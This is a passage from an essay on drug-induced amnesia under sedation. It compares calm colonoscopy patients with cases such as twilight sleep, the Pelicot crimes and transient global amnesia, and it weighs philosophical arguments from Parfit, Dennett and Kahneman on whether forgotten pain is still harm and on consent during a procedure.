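Kate Johnson's nightmares after her gastroscopy came from a memory she had expected to lose. Other people have been upset by the missing time itself. Their experiences can help explain why most patients stay calm, because each of them lacked something that an ordinary colonoscopy patient has, such as a warning beforehand or a nurse she trusts to tell her what happened.

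### Hours missing from a trip

In the 1980s, some air travelers began taking triazolam, a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, to sleep on long flights and work the next day. In 1987 the neurologist Harold Morris and his Cleveland Clinic colleague Melinda Estes described three travelers who lost several hours of memory after taking it. All three were neurologists flying from New York to Europe for a scientific meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mixing Jet-Lag Drug, Alcohol Linked to Amnesia*. None had drunk enough to be intoxicated, though Morris could not say how much the alcohol and the travel had contributed to the amnesia.

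The three changed money and found their way around foreign cities, and their companions noticed nothing odd. The next day they could not remember doing it. Morris compared the gap to a piece cut out of a tape recording.

The newspaper did not report whether the neurologists were frightened, so their case is not evidence that an unexpected gap upsets people. They were also better able than most to cope with one, because they had companions who could account for the missing hours and knew enough about the brain to suspect the pill. Morris's advice was practical: people who take the drug with champagne on a flight should not plan to do anything as demanding as negotiating a peace treaty when they land.

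Another man on triazolam had more trouble explaining what was happening to him. *Early morning insomnia, daytime anxiety* (1985) describes a patient who had become dependent on the drug. Twice, in the late afternoon, he got ready to eat something and didn't remember that he had already eaten it the night before. One evening he came home, found his apartment unlocked, and immediately wondered whether someone was trying to "play tricks" with his mind. His doctors admitted him to the hospital to take him off triazolam.

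His suspicion may have come from the dependence or from his anxiety rather than from the amnesia. But amnesia could feed it, because a person who finds traces of something he did but can't remember doing is likely to suspect someone else.

### Patients who got no warning, or who said no

Older patients may have a particular reason to fear an unexplained gap. In one of the *Letters to the Editor* published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, the writer warns that elderly patients "may have significant difficulty following surgery" if nobody tells them about the amnesia, and that others can mistake midazolam's effects for cognitive decline. According to the letter, the drug sedates older people at about half the usual concentration and takes roughly twice as long to leave their bodies. A seventy-five-year-old who keeps asking the same question that evening could alarm both herself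 and her daughter, and a brief explanation that morning might prevent this.

Some patients know about the amnesia and refuse it. In a 2016 complaint on the Drugs.com page *Midazolam User Reviews & Ratings*, a surgical patient describes telling the anesthesiologist "that I did not want memory-blocking drugs." The anesthesiologist proposed propofol, and the patient agreed. In the recovery room, the patient had double vision, felt the room spinning, and learned that staff had also given Versed, a brand of midazolam.

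The patient seems angrier about the side effects and the broken agreement than about the missing time. Propofol usually causes amnesia too, and the patient had been happy with it before. If staff had asked about midazolam and explained why they wanted to use it, the patient might have accepted the same gap in memory.

In *Sign here please* (2008), a blog post about consent, an anesthetist recalls a patient who asked whether anyone would give her Versed without telling her. The anesthetist replied that they never gave it without making sure that the patient wanted it and knew about the possible memory loss. Not every anesthetist would make sure of both. The post also mentions a website with hundreds of furious comments from people who had bad experiences with the drug. Hundreds of comments are few compared with the millions of people who receive sedatives each year, but most unhappy patients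 never post anything, so the comments don't show how common the problem is.

A person can also agree to the drug, forget the procedure as planned, and still be uneasy. In *Amnesia drugs*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, someone who had forgotten an endoscopy was bothered by the thought that "I might have been in terrible pain." Staff had said that one of the drugs was Demerol, an opioid painkiller, which reassured the patient somewhat but did not settle the question. The worry is reasonable, since the woman having the colonoscopy did feel pain and forgot it. To resolve it, a patient needs an honest account from someone who was in the room.

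### Forgetting a birth

The largest public campaign for drug-induced amnesia was about childbirth. In the early 1900s, doctors in the German city of Freiburg began giving women in labor morphine and scopolamine, which impairs memory by blocking the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. The morphine dulled some of the pain, and the doctors relied on scopolamine to make women forget the rest. They tested a woman's memory during labor, for instance by showing her something and later asking whether she recognized it. If she did, they gave her more scopolamine. People called the result twilight sleep.

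In 1914, after a popular magazine described the method, American women formed the National Twilight Sleep Association and pressed hospitals to offer it. Many mothers who spoke in favor of it remembered waking to find they had a baby and no memory of pain. Women under the drugs could scream and thrash, and staff sometimes restrained them or padded their beds. The mothers' later enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of how the labor felt, but it shows that people can want a gap that lasts for hours and covers one of the most important events of their lives.

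The campaign faded after a year or two, partly because of doubts about safety, but American hospitals went on using scopolamine for decades, often routinely. By 1958, readers of the Ladies' Home Journal were writing in about cruelty in maternity wards, including women left strapped down in labor. Their anger was mostly about the restraint and neglect, so we can't treat it as a rejection of amnesia. But unlike the women of 1914, who had asked for the drugs, many women in the 1950s got whatever the hospital usually gave.

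Today, a woman having a cesarean is usually awake, with her lower body numb, and can see her baby as soon as it is born. Midazolam would make her less anxious but could keep her from remembering that moment, which is one reason many anesthetists avoid it or wait until after the birth. Waiting may not fully protect the memory, because in the cesarean study that Nobukuni and colleagues describe, midazolam also seemed to weaken memories from the minute before the injection.

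There seem to be no good figures on how many mothers regret such a gap. Some probably regret it a good deal, because most parents want to remember first seeing their child. A mother who panicked on the operating table might still prefer to lose the memory, especially if her partner was there and can describe the moment to her.

### When the patient remembers something that did not happen

Sedatives can also leave false memories. Dundee's *Fantasies during sedation with intravenous midazolam or diazepam* (1990) collects 41 incidents in which women reported fantasies during sedation. Twenty-seven had some sexual element, and 20 were unpleasant. The fantasies followed a logical order, and all of the women were certain they were real. Some took legal action against the person who had sedated them.

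Of the 25 reports Dundee had that could be checked, 17 described events that had not happened. The checks did not show the other eight to be false, so the study does not prove that such reports are always imaginary. Doctors and others have used the amnesia from midazolam to commit sexual assaults, as *Sexual hallucinations during and after sedation and anaesthesia* (2003) makes clear. Even the fantasies often had some basis in fact. In nine of 13 clear descriptions, Dundee found a connection with something that had happened under sedation.

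All the incidents in Dundee's collection involved doses that doctors considered large by 1990. Nobody knows how often ordinary doses have this effect. Estimates vary widely across 28 papers published between 1975 and 2020, according to a review reported in The Psychologist. The Conversation's *Anesthesia can cause disturbing sexual hallucinations leading to lasting psychological trauma* cites a 1984 review in which 18% of patients had trouble telling reality from fantasy during or shortly after sedation. That figure covers all kinds of confusion, and one of the three drugs reviewed was ketamine, which is known for causing vivid dreams.

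A woman who wakes from sedation believing that her dentist assaulted her is upset about the assault, not about forgetting. But the amnesia makes her position worse, because she may have one vivid scene with nothing before or after it to check it against, and the only witness may be the man she suspects. Dundee advised that a responsible third person should always be present when a woman is treated under sedation or recovering from it. This protects the patient from assault and the clinician from a false accusation, and gives the patient someone to ask about what happened.

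### Gisèle Pelicot

For about nine years, until 2020, Dominique Pelicot, a Frenchman, secretly drugged his wife, Gisèle. He and dozens of strangers he invited to their home raped her while she was unconscious. A court convicted him and 50 other men in 2024. Leszkiewicz (2025) writes in *Rewriting the story of Gisèle Pelicot* that Pelicot hid sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication in her morning coffee or evening ice cream, and that the drugs sedated her for up to eight hours at a time. According to Longman-Rood in *The unbreakable Gisèle Pelicot*, one of them was lorazepam. French anesthetists gave the same benzodiazepine to surgical patients in the premedication trial by Maurice-Szamburski and colleagues.

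Pelicot learned about the drugs and the assaults only when the police showed her evidence in November 2020. For years before that, she knew only that she had gaps in her memory. *Woman in France Testifies Against Husband* (Porter, 2024) reports that she would wake with no memory of saying goodbye to her children, watching a movie or going to bed. These were trivial things to forget, but the "total blackouts," as she called them, frightened her so much that she stopped driving.

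Pelicot thought she had Alzheimer's disease or a brain tumor. Her mother had died of a brain tumor when Pelicot was nine, and she was convinced she would die of one that doctors couldn't find, according to Infobae's *Gisèle Pelicot, la mujer violada por su marido y 50 hombres* (2026). She saw specialists and had a brain scan, but got no diagnosis. In an interview quoted in The Irish Times' *People thought I had a stroke or Alzheimer’s* (2026), she said that having no memory of those times terrified her.

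Other people's memories did not comfort her, because they were more evidence that something was wrong. Infobae reports that her friends and children kept asking whether she really didn't remember a conversation they had had. Her husband, who knew the truth, drove her to her medical appointments and seemed supportive.

Pelicot also lost weight and hair and had gynecological problems, so the memory gaps were not her only reason to fear a serious disease. Still, she singled out the memory loss as terrifying, and at that time she had no idea that anyone had harmed her.

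She felt a different kind of distress when the police told her the truth. She did not recognize herself in the photographs and at first thought somebody had doctored them. In her memoir, as quoted in Cobham's *Everyone needs to see the faces of the rapists*, she recalls thinking, "It happened to me, but it wasn't me." She considered suicide in the days that followed, according to Porter, and four years later told the court that she was "a field of ruins" inside. She has had no blackouts since the day she went to the police station.

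She still had no memory of the assaults. According to Truthdig's *Betrayal of Identity*, the memories that troubled her most were of a happy marriage. She did not know what to make of them, or whether she could keep them. If she lost those fifty years, she wrote, "it would be as if I had never existed." Forgetting the assaults did not spare her distress, because she learned about them another way, and that changed the meaning of things she did remember.

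One case can't show how amnesia affects assault victims in general. *Is amnesia in women victims of sexual assault a risk factor* (Jantzi, Demessence and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 209 women who went to a Geneva hospital after reporting a sexual assault. Ninety-six had lost some or all memory of the assault. Doctors recorded symptoms of PTSD, such as intense anxiety, in 32.3% of these women and 41.6% of those who remembered it.

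The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true difference between 22 percentage points fewer women with symptoms in the amnesia group and four points more, so the study can't rule out that forgetting protects considerably or not at all. Nearly nine in ten women came within three days of the assault, too early to diagnose PTSD, and the doctors who recorded the symptoms were not psychiatrists. Most of the women with amnesia had taken alcohol or drugs, but some may have forgotten because of shock, which could affect later symptoms differently.

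Earlier studies conflict as well. Jantzi and colleagues cite one in which amnesia seemed protective and another in which a short period of amnesia was associated with a higher risk of PTSD. They also cite evidence that taking benzodiazepines during or just after an assault raises the risk, though this link could arise because the most distressed victims are the most likely to take a calming drug afterwards.

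### A gap that no drug caused

One neurologist suggested that Pelicot might have transient global amnesia, a condition in which a person suddenly stops forming new memories and recovers within a day. *Transient Global Amnesia*, a review for emergency doctors, gives an average duration of about four to six hours. The patient is usually middle-aged or older, knows who she is, and can still carry out complex tasks. But she asks the same questions every few minutes, such as how she got to the hospital. Afterwards she often remembers little or nothing of the episode. Doctors disagree about the cause, but the condition has no known long-term risks.

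Transient global amnesia is a useful comparison because it resembles amnesia from midazolam without the drug's calming effect. *ED Evaluation of Transient Global Amnesia* (Brown, 1997) describes one example patient who is calm and cooperative while he asks his wife the same question over and over, and another who says she feels fine and wants to go home. It reports that patients often lack insight into the problem while their families are very frightened. At least some people, then, can forget everything that happens and not be upset, even without a sedative.

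But the condition frightens many patients. The emergency review describes episodes as often frightening for both patients and their families, and *Transient global amnesia following a transoceanic flight* (Rashid and Starer, 2006) calls the sudden memory loss especially alarming to the person who has it. Wikipedia's *Transient global amnesia* mentions raised anxiety or depression during episodes, although anxious people may simply be more prone to them.

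People with transient global amnesia can also lose memories of the hours before the episode began, which may explain some of this fear. A patient may find herself in a hospital with no idea why. Under sedation, a colonoscopy patient on midazolam still remembers the consent talk, so she can work out that she is having a colonoscopy whenever she wonders where she is.

Families often worry about dementia, and the emergency review advises doctors to explain that the episode will pass and does no lasting harm. It ranks reassurance and a safe place to wait among the most important things a doctor can offer. This advice is based on clinical experience because nobody has published a trial of any medical treatment for the condition.

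### Which explanation fits

The table compares these cases with an ordinary colonoscopy under midazolam. "Brief" means about an hour or less, and "agreed to" refers to the memory gap, not just the drug or the procedure. Some entries are judgments, especially where patients' experiences varied.

| Case | Expected | Agreed to | Brief | Content unwanted | Trusted witnesses | Nothing bad done | Reaction |
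|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colonoscopy | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, apart from pain | Calm |
| Travelers on triazolam | No | No | No, hours | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Midazolam without a warning | No | No | Usually | Usually | Yes | Usually | Sometimes confusion or anger |
| Twilight sleep in 1914 | Yes | Yes | No, hours | The pain, not the birth | Staff | Doubtful | Many women wanted it |
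| Midazolam at a cesarean | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | No | Yes | Yes | Probably regret, in some |
| Sexual fantasies under sedation | No | Varies | Usually | Yes | Not if she suspects them | Usually | Distress about the imagined event |
| Gisèle Pelicot, before she knew | No | No | No, hours, many times | No | Only in appearance | No | Terror |
| Transient global amnesia | No | No | No, hours | No | Usually | Yes | Often fear |

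Whether people expected the gap best fits the pattern of who was distressed. Pelicot and the patients with transient global amnesia, who were afraid of the gap itself, did not expect it. The women who campaigned for twilight sleep knew that they would lose hours and wanted to. The warning itself probably matters less than the harmless explanation it provides. A colonoscopy patient who can't remember the last half hour knows why, whereas Pelicot thought she had a tumor or Alzheimer's. If so, a harmless explanation given afterwards should also help, and doctors' experience with transient global amnesia suggests that it does.

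Consent seems to affect anger more than fear. People with transient global amnesia did not consent to their memory gap, but they have nobody to blame for it, and they fear illness. The patient who refused memory-blocking drugs knew what had caused the gap and was angry because staff had ignored the refusal. A person could presumably expect a gap, understand it, and still resent having had no choice.

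The shortness of sedation gaps doesn't fully explain why patients accept them. General anesthesia often lasts for hours, and patients are no more troubled by losing those hours than by losing half an hour of a colonoscopy. Each of Pelicot's gaps lasted up to eight hours, about as long as a night's sleep, and a single one might not have troubled her. But she had good reason to fear that the gaps would continue and that they were a sign of something getting worse. A patient who knows that her memory will be back to normal by the evening doesn't have that fear.

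People are more likely to regret a memory gap if they wanted to remember what they lost. AFibber was disappointed to lose the interesting minutes before heart surgery, and a mother may be sorry to lose the first sight of her baby. But this does not explain fear, because Pelicot was terrified by losing evenings in which, as far as she knew, she had watched a film and gone to bed.

Trusted witnesses help only if they can explain why the memory is missing as well as what happened. Pelicot's children could tell her what she had said on the telephone, but that made the gaps more worrying because they couldn't tell her why she had forgotten. After a colonoscopy, the nurse can explain both. The patient also has to believe the nurse. The women with sexual fantasies found it hard to trust what witnesses told them, whereas Pelicot mistakenly trusted her husband.

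A gap can also cause distress without hiding anything bad. Nothing bad happens to most people with transient global amnesia, and Pelicot was terrified before she had any idea of the assaults. But her reaction when she learned of them in 2020 shows how much patients' calm depends on what they believe about the missing time. A colonoscopy patient is calm because she assumes the staff looked after her, and she would be just as calm if they had mistreated her and she never found out.

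Sedatives may also keep patients relaxed after the procedure, an explanation the table leaves out. This could explain some of the good humor in the recovery room, but it can't explain calm that lasts for weeks. Pelicot repeatedly had benzodiazepines in her body for years, yet she was frightened between doses.

None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. Pelicot's situation before 2020 differed from an ordinary colonoscopy in every column of the table, so no one could tell from her case alone which difference mattered. Transient global amnesia is a better test because nobody wrongs the patient and people who care about her are usually around, but it also differs from sedation in length, content, and the lack of a calming drug.

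The cases are also a selected sample. Doctors publish reports about patients who surprise them, people write complaints when they are angry, and journalists covered Pelicot because the crimes were extreme. None of these sources would include someone who lost an evening to a sleeping pill and laughed about it. The people with transient global amnesia whom doctors see are also partly a selected group, because a family that is not worried may never call an ambulance.

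### Trials of telling patients what to expect

To test whether expectation keeps people calm, researchers would have to vary it and keep everything else the same. Trials of preparatory information come closest, because they randomly assign patients to hear more or less about a procedure beforehand. In the 1970s, for example, the nursing researcher Jean Johnson and the psychologist Howard Leventhal told some patients what they would feel during a gastroscopy. These patients tended to show less distress than those who had not been told. Reviews of the many later trials of psychological preparation for surgery have generally found small benefits for mood and pain, though many of the trials were of poor quality.

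The usual explanation is that people find a strange sensation less threatening if they recognize it as the one they were told about. Someone who knows the tube will make her gag is less likely to think she is choking. If this is right, the description has to match the experience for a warning to help. That could be why a general warning about accidental awareness that did not mention paralysis did not seem to help patients in NAP5.

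A description that matches what a patient will experience with a memory gap would be more specific than "you may have some amnesia." The doctor might say, "You'll be awake and talking to us. Afterwards you'll probably remember the needle, and then the recovery room, and you may think we haven't started yet." A patient who wakes up thinking that has a good chance of recognizing what has happened.

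But these trials were about pain, fear and recovery, and none of them seems to have tested a warning about memory loss. They support the idea that accurate expectations make unpleasant sensations easier to bear, though they don't show that such expectations also make missing time easier to accept. A warning could even backfire by making some patients worry about a gap they would never have noticed.

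A direct test would not be difficult. Every patient would get midazolam and the hospital's usual consent talk, which should already mention amnesia. Half of them, chosen at random, would also hear the detailed description. A week later, an interviewer who did not know which patients had heard it would ask everyone whether they had noticed a gap and how they felt about it.

The trial would have to be large, because so few patients mind the amnesia. In the German trial of midazolam before surgery, at most about 6% of the patients with amnesia found it unpleasant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%, researchers would need roughly 750 patients with amnesia in each group. They would need fewer if they asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, or if they recruited older patients already worried about their memory, who probably find an unexplained gap most frightening.

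## Does forgetting cancel the harm? The philosophical arguments

A patient who goes home content after a colonoscopy may have felt no pain, or she may have felt pain and forgotten it. Her mood would be the same either way, so we can't judge from it whether the painful procedure was worse for her.

Conscious Entities (2013), a philosophy blog, describes a disagreement between the blogger and a friend who thinks that a completely forgotten pain is as good as no pain at all. The friend accepts that he would have minded at the time, but he sees nothing to worry about now because his mind is exactly as it would be if he had never felt the pain.

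His argument needs two premises. The first is that a past event should concern a person now only if it still affects her. The second is that a forgotten pain no longer affects her, which may be false if the pain left an implicit memory or strained her heart. Even if both premises are true, they show only that she has no reason to be upset today. An hour-long headache from ten years ago is no reason to be upset today either, but it was still bad while it lasted.

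The blogger thinks forgotten pain matters, but admits this view has awkward consequences. People forget things all the time, so they may have many forgotten pains to worry about. It is also unclear whether someone should worry about a pain she remembers but never had.

### Dennett's drug

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) imagined a drug that lets a patient feel pain but paralyzes her so she can't show it, and leaves her with no memory of it afterwards, as William Rapaport summarizes it on AskPhilosophers (2011).

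To the surgeon, an operation with this drug would look the same as one with a good anesthetic, because the patient would lie still and wake up without complaint. But she would be in agony throughout, so hardly anyone would accept the drug as an anesthetic. If they are right to reject it, amnesia is no substitute for anesthesia, and a patient's stillness and later contentment don't show that she felt nothing.

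The example doesn't show that any real anesthetic works this way. The isolated forearm technique was designed to check for something similar, and most patients do not respond to it. Forgotten pain also may not be the only thing wrong with the drug. Paralysis is frightening too, as the NAP5 patients found, and a patient might also object that her doctor had deceived her. A fairer test of the friend's view would leave out the paralysis and let the patient agree beforehand.

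Some doctors have induced amnesia to avoid complaints. A prominent anesthesiologist told Dennett that when his team thought a patient might have been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine "to get us off the hook."

Infants have been through something even closer to Dennett's example. According to *Don't pass on paediatric pain* (Cocks, 2014), standard care in many hospitals as late as the mid-1980s was to perform open heart surgery on infants with no anesthesia, only a drug to keep them still. The practice became a scandal after Jill Lawson, whose son Jeffrey had undergone such an operation, took the story to the Washington Post.

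The surgeons needed no amnesia drug, because infants would not remember the operation. But Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes evidence that painful experiences harmed newborns' later brain development and that pain relief, for example during surgery, improved outcomes. A newborn's brain is still developing, so the same may not be true of a sixty-year-old. Still, these infants are a counterexample to the idea that pain has no effects if nobody can remember it.

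### Parfit's two operations

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in a hospital where he needs a safe but very painful operation. He can't have an anesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug will remove his memories of the last few hours. He asks the nurse when his operation will be, but she isn't sure which of two patients he is. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today.

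Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he was the patient who had ten hours of pain yesterday rather than the one who will have an hour of it today. He thinks most people would feel the same.

This preference does not show that forgetting cancels harm, because Parfit would have the same preference in a second case without amnesia. In that case he remembers suffering yesterday, but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the surgery is over, or he suffered for two hours and has another hour to come. He would prefer the first, even though it means five hours of pain in total instead of three. So his relief comes from the pain being over, and he would feel it whether or not he remembered the pain. Parfit calls this attitude the bias toward the future.

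He put amnesia in the first case only to make the comparison fair. Nobody remembers a future pain, so he removed the memory of the past pain as well.

Parfit uses the cases against the theory that a rational, self-interested person should care equally about every part of her life. He argues that if most of us don't think the patient's preference is irrational, defenders of that theory can't simply say that the timing of a pain makes no difference. This argument assumes that our reactions are a good guide to what is rational. Parfit also had doubts about the bias. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said he was inclined to think the passage of time is a myth, which would support caring equally about past and future experiences.

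Parfit is much firmer about pain that a person will later forget. He says a patient who faces an hour of painful surgery today has good reason to be concerned, even if he knows the drug will make him forget it. To deny this, Parfit argues, we would have to claim that a woman who knows she is about to die has no reason to care whether her death will be painful, since she won't remember that either.

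He does mention a more extreme view, held by some writers, that a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anesthetic. He calls this view controversial. The patient would have no memories of her life while she was suffering, and no memory of the suffering afterwards. Midazolam doesn't cause this double amnesia. The woman having a colonoscopy still knew who she was and why she was there, so even on this view she had reason to care about the pain at the bend in her bowel.

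Parfit had some experience of this kind of forgetting. In a passage about sleeping pills, he describes pills that let him stay awake for an hour but left him with no memory of the second half of it. During that half hour, he says, he was psychologically continuous with his past self but not with the man who would wake up the next morning. (He calls this retrograde amnesia, but because he lost time after taking the pill, it was anterograde.)

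### Do people really care less about past pain?

Experiments support the bias toward the future, but in a weaker form than Parfit describes. In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people how much they should be paid for five hours of dull data entry. People who imagined doing the work a month from now wanted about twice as much as people who imagined having done it a month ago.

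Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) studied pain more directly in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, and found that adults and children preferred pain to be in the past when the amounts were equal. But from the age of seven, participants typically gave up this preference as soon as the past pain was greater than the future pain. Parfit, by contrast, expected most people to accept ten hours of past pain to avoid one hour in the future.

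The difference may come from the questions. An imagined pain in a psychology experiment is mild and nobody has to face it, so participants may have chosen the smaller number. Parfit's reader is asked to imagine lying in a hospital bed, waiting to hear whether the operation is over or still to come. Someone really about to have the operation might well agree with Parfit.

Parfit also thought the bias toward the future was weaker when the sufferer is someone else. He imagined learning that his mother had suffered terribly before she died, and thought it would comfort him little that her suffering was over. If so, a nurse who has watched a patient cry out can't dismiss the pain just because it is past. But Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future*, did not find that people were neutral about the timing of other people's experiences, so the difference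 between how people judge their own experiences and those of others is less sharp than philosophers had assumed.

None of these results shows that people care less about pain because they have forgotten it. Researchers could test this by describing two equally painful past operations and telling participants that they remember only one. The researchers could then ask which operation was worse for the patient and, separately, which one participants would rather have had.

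### Kahneman's operation

Kahneman, whose colonoscopy research showed how little a procedure's length affects patients' memories of it, put a similar question more bluntly in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He asks readers to imagine that they face a painful operation during which they will be conscious and will scream and beg the surgeon to stop. Afterwards, a drug will completely wipe out the memory. He then asks how they feel about this prospect.

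Most people Kahneman asked were remarkably indifferent, and some said they didn't care at all. He felt pity for the person who would suffer, but no more than he would for a stranger. He explained this by distinguishing the experiencing self, which lives through each moment, from the remembering self, which remembers the story of what happened and makes the decisions, and he identified with the remembering self.

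Parfit's second patient is in almost the same situation, but Parfit thought most people would be concerned about the hour of pain, and Kahneman thought most would not. Neither reports an experiment. In Parfit's example the operation is only hours away, and people care more about pain that is close. Kahneman's listeners were not about to have surgery, and they may not have imagined the screaming vividly. The survey by Rowley and colleagues is closer to Parfit's view, since most respondents objected to awareness during surgery even if they forgot it.

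Even if Kahneman was right about most people, his example shows only what they care about, and they may be mistaken. People neglect their future selves when they smoke or fail to save for old age, but we don't conclude that their later illness or poverty is harmless. If the experiencing self is like a stranger, agreeing to the operation is like volunteering a stranger for it, which seems worse than volunteering oneself.

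### "No memory, no harm" in the clinic

Stewart, the nurse anesthetist who complained about midazolam in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter in 2000, thought many doctors had already accepted the friend's view. Sedation originally helped patients stay calm while a local anesthetic dealt with the pain. After midazolam arrived, he wrote, doctors cared less and less about real comfort.

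Stewart's practical advice does not depend on whether forgetting cancels the harm. He treats movement as a sign that the patient needs more pain relief, even if she is asleep. If staff have to hold her down, he wants an anesthesia professional in the room. He also rejects the defense that patients seem to come through unharmed, because many patients would probably survive abdominal surgery on midazolam and an opioid, and nobody thinks that would make it good care. His view that every movement means pain is too strong, since some movements are reflexes, but it is still sensible to check for pain whenever a patient moves.

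In the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2014, the philosopher Walter Glannon argued that pain during surgery can harm a patient even if she forgets it, but only for as long as she feels it. The memory can do much more damage, for example by causing PTSD. Glannon therefore thought that an anesthetist who found a patient awake during surgery would be justified in giving her a safe drug to block the memory, even without her consent. But he did not think doctors could tell patients before major surgery that any pain would not be bad for them because they would forget it.

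Glannon also suggested that amnesia might reduce suffering during a procedure. Part of what makes pain terrible is the fear of more, and a patient can't fear a repeat of something she has forgotten. This might help when painful moments are ten minutes apart, but it would help much less when they are seconds apart, because short-term memory seems to survive midazolam.

*Memories removed* (McCredie, 2014) retells the real case that Glannon used as an example of a justified erasure. A young woman was awake during a biopsy when she overheard that she had a "really, really bad cancer." She became extremely distressed, and the anesthetist quickly gave her propofol. She forgot the remark, and her surgeon, Scott Haig, was able to tell her the news later, more kindly.

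Haig was grateful at first, but he saw from the nurses' faces that they objected to someone taking ten minutes of a patient's life without her consent. More than a decade later, he still felt something about it had been wrong. The wrong he had in mind was closer to what angered the Drugs.com patient who had refused memory-blocking drugs. It can't have been pain, because the woman lost only a memory of distress and probably benefited.

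The propofol may not have erased anything. The medical editor of the journal that published McCredie's column later added a note saying that a senior anesthetist doubted such drugs affect memories formed before they are given. *Fiddling with memory* (2014), a reply to Glannon by the anesthetist Andrew Davidson, also argues that neither propofol nor midazolam can erase an existing memory. That may be slightly too strong for propofol, which seems to weaken recent memories, but weakening a neutral memory is very different from reliably erasing the memory of a cancer diagnosis.

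Davidson's more important point, described in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna 2022), is that doctors already face this question, even without a perfect amnesia drug, because infants and people with dementia can't form lasting memories. If forgetting canceled harm, doctors could skip pain relief for a woman with advanced dementia, and almost everyone would think that cruel.

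He also argued that in ordinary sedation, doctors already tolerate some pain if the patient will forget it. Many patients wince or wriggle during a procedure, and "some may even tell you it hurts," he wrote, as quoted by SBS. He told the journalist Kate Johnson that doctors don't aim for this but find it hard to get the dose right. That difficulty excuses misjudging a dose, but it doesn't excuse ignoring a patient who then says it hurts.

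### The best case for relying on amnesia

A doctor can rely on amnesia without believing that forgotten pain is harmless. Suppose a procedure causes two minutes of strong pain. A patient who remembers it may have nightmares or be too frightened to come back for her next colonoscopy. Forgetting is better for her because it may prevent these later harms, even though she still suffers for the two minutes.

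Preventing all pain also has risks. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists (2021), sedation usually has fewer side effects than a general anesthetic and may suit some patients whose medical problems make general anesthesia harder. Opioid painkillers can cause nausea and slow breathing. If preventing two minutes of pain required a significant risk to a frail patient's life, most people would probably choose the pain.

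Salis and Brenna turn this into a rule. Under this rule, doctors should give enough pain relief to keep pain below the level at which it harms the body, for example by sharply raising blood pressure, and use an amnesia drug to stop any remaining pain from becoming a lasting memory. They think the rule is the unspoken justification for conscious sedation.

Salis and Brenna reach this conclusion partly through their definition of harm. They separate phenomenal pain, the immediate physical experience, from abstract pain, which includes the memories, fears and changes in behavior that come from the experience. They define harm as a lasting fall in a person's well-being. On that definition, a minute of agony that leaves no trace isn't a harm, however bad it was. Someone who thinks forgotten pain matters will reject the definition. But Salis and Brenna accept that doctors have an ethical reason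 to reduce pain further even when it isn't damaging the body, so in practice the disagreement may be small.

The safety argument is also more limited than it seems. It is a reason to choose sedation over general anesthesia, but when a sedated patient says she is in pain, her doctor can usually pause, go more slowly, let some air out of the bowel, or give a little more painkiller. Amnesia is a good backup for the pain that remains after these steps.

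### A patient who says "stop"

Suppose the woman having a colonoscopy agrees to it at nine o'clock, after her doctor tells her she may feel some discomfort but probably won't remember it. At half past nine, with the camera at a bend in her bowel, she says, "Stop. I don't want any more." The doctor takes another five minutes to finish. At half past ten she remembers none of it, and says it was easy and she would come back. Her judgments at these three times conflict.

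Her first judgment is the best informed about why she is having the procedure. But agreeing to a colonoscopy with some discomfort isn't the same as agreeing that her doctor could ignore her if she asked to stop. She also had to guess how bad the pain would be.

Her second judgment is the only one she makes while she can feel the pain. The Royal College of Anaesthetists says patients under moderate sedation can usually talk normally and follow simple instructions, so her words carry some meaning. But midazolam may stop her from weighing a few more minutes of pain against the risk of an undetected cancer, and she may not remember what the doctor told her about that risk a few minutes earlier.

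She makes her third judgment with a clear head but without knowing what happened. She would have said the same if the doctor had stopped at once, or if she had screamed for twenty minutes. Her judgment is good evidence that she isn't distressed now, but it can't justify the doctor ignoring her. If the doctor told her exactly what had happened and she said she was glad they had finished, that would mean more, because she would be judging the actual event. It still wouldn't be consent, because it would come too late to change anything.

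So the doctor should act on the second judgment by no longer moving the camera, treating the pain and asking her again. Her request to stop is a good reason to check on her even if she is confused, so the doctor doesn't need to decide whether she is competent to refuse.

British guidance recommends much the same. According to the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), a patient who has the capacity to decide can withdraw her consent at any time, including during a procedure. If she objects, the practitioner should stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong, and explain what would happen if they didn't finish. Sometimes an apparent objection is a cry of pain, and she may agree to continue once staff reassure her. If stopping would put her life at risk, the practitioner may be entitled to go on until the danger has passed.

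The guide also says that pain, panic and shock can reduce a patient's capacity. If she can't make the decision, the practitioner may sometimes continue in her best interests, but must not use this as an excuse to ignore her distress. The British Society of Gastroenterology's guideline on consent for endoscopy (Everett and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar approach. The guidance gives no weight to whether she will remember objecting.

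In the colonoscopy, this would usually mean pausing for a minute or two. If the woman feels better after more fentanyl and says the doctor can go on, her answer now matches the one she gave at nine o'clock. If she clearly understands and still says no, the doctor should take the camera out, even if she has to repeat the bowel preparation and come back another day. If the doctor has just removed a polyp and the site is bleeding heavily, the doctor should treat the bleeding first.

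A patient could try to settle the matter in advance by saying, "If I ask you to stop, give me more painkiller, but please finish." This would help a doctor who later had to judge the best interests of someone too sedated to decide. But I don't think it should override a clear refusal from a patient who still understands her situation, because she may have learned something about the pain since giving the instruction.

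Doctors can make such conflicts less likely by telling patients beforehand what may happen. The anesthesiologist Aeyal Raz tells his patients that they will be awake, that they may or may not remember it, and that he will give them more sedation or painkiller if they say they are uncomfortable. In *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, a reply to Glannon, Shepherd argues that telling patients they might become aware during surgery, and what to expect if they do, would respect their autonomy and could reduce the harm.

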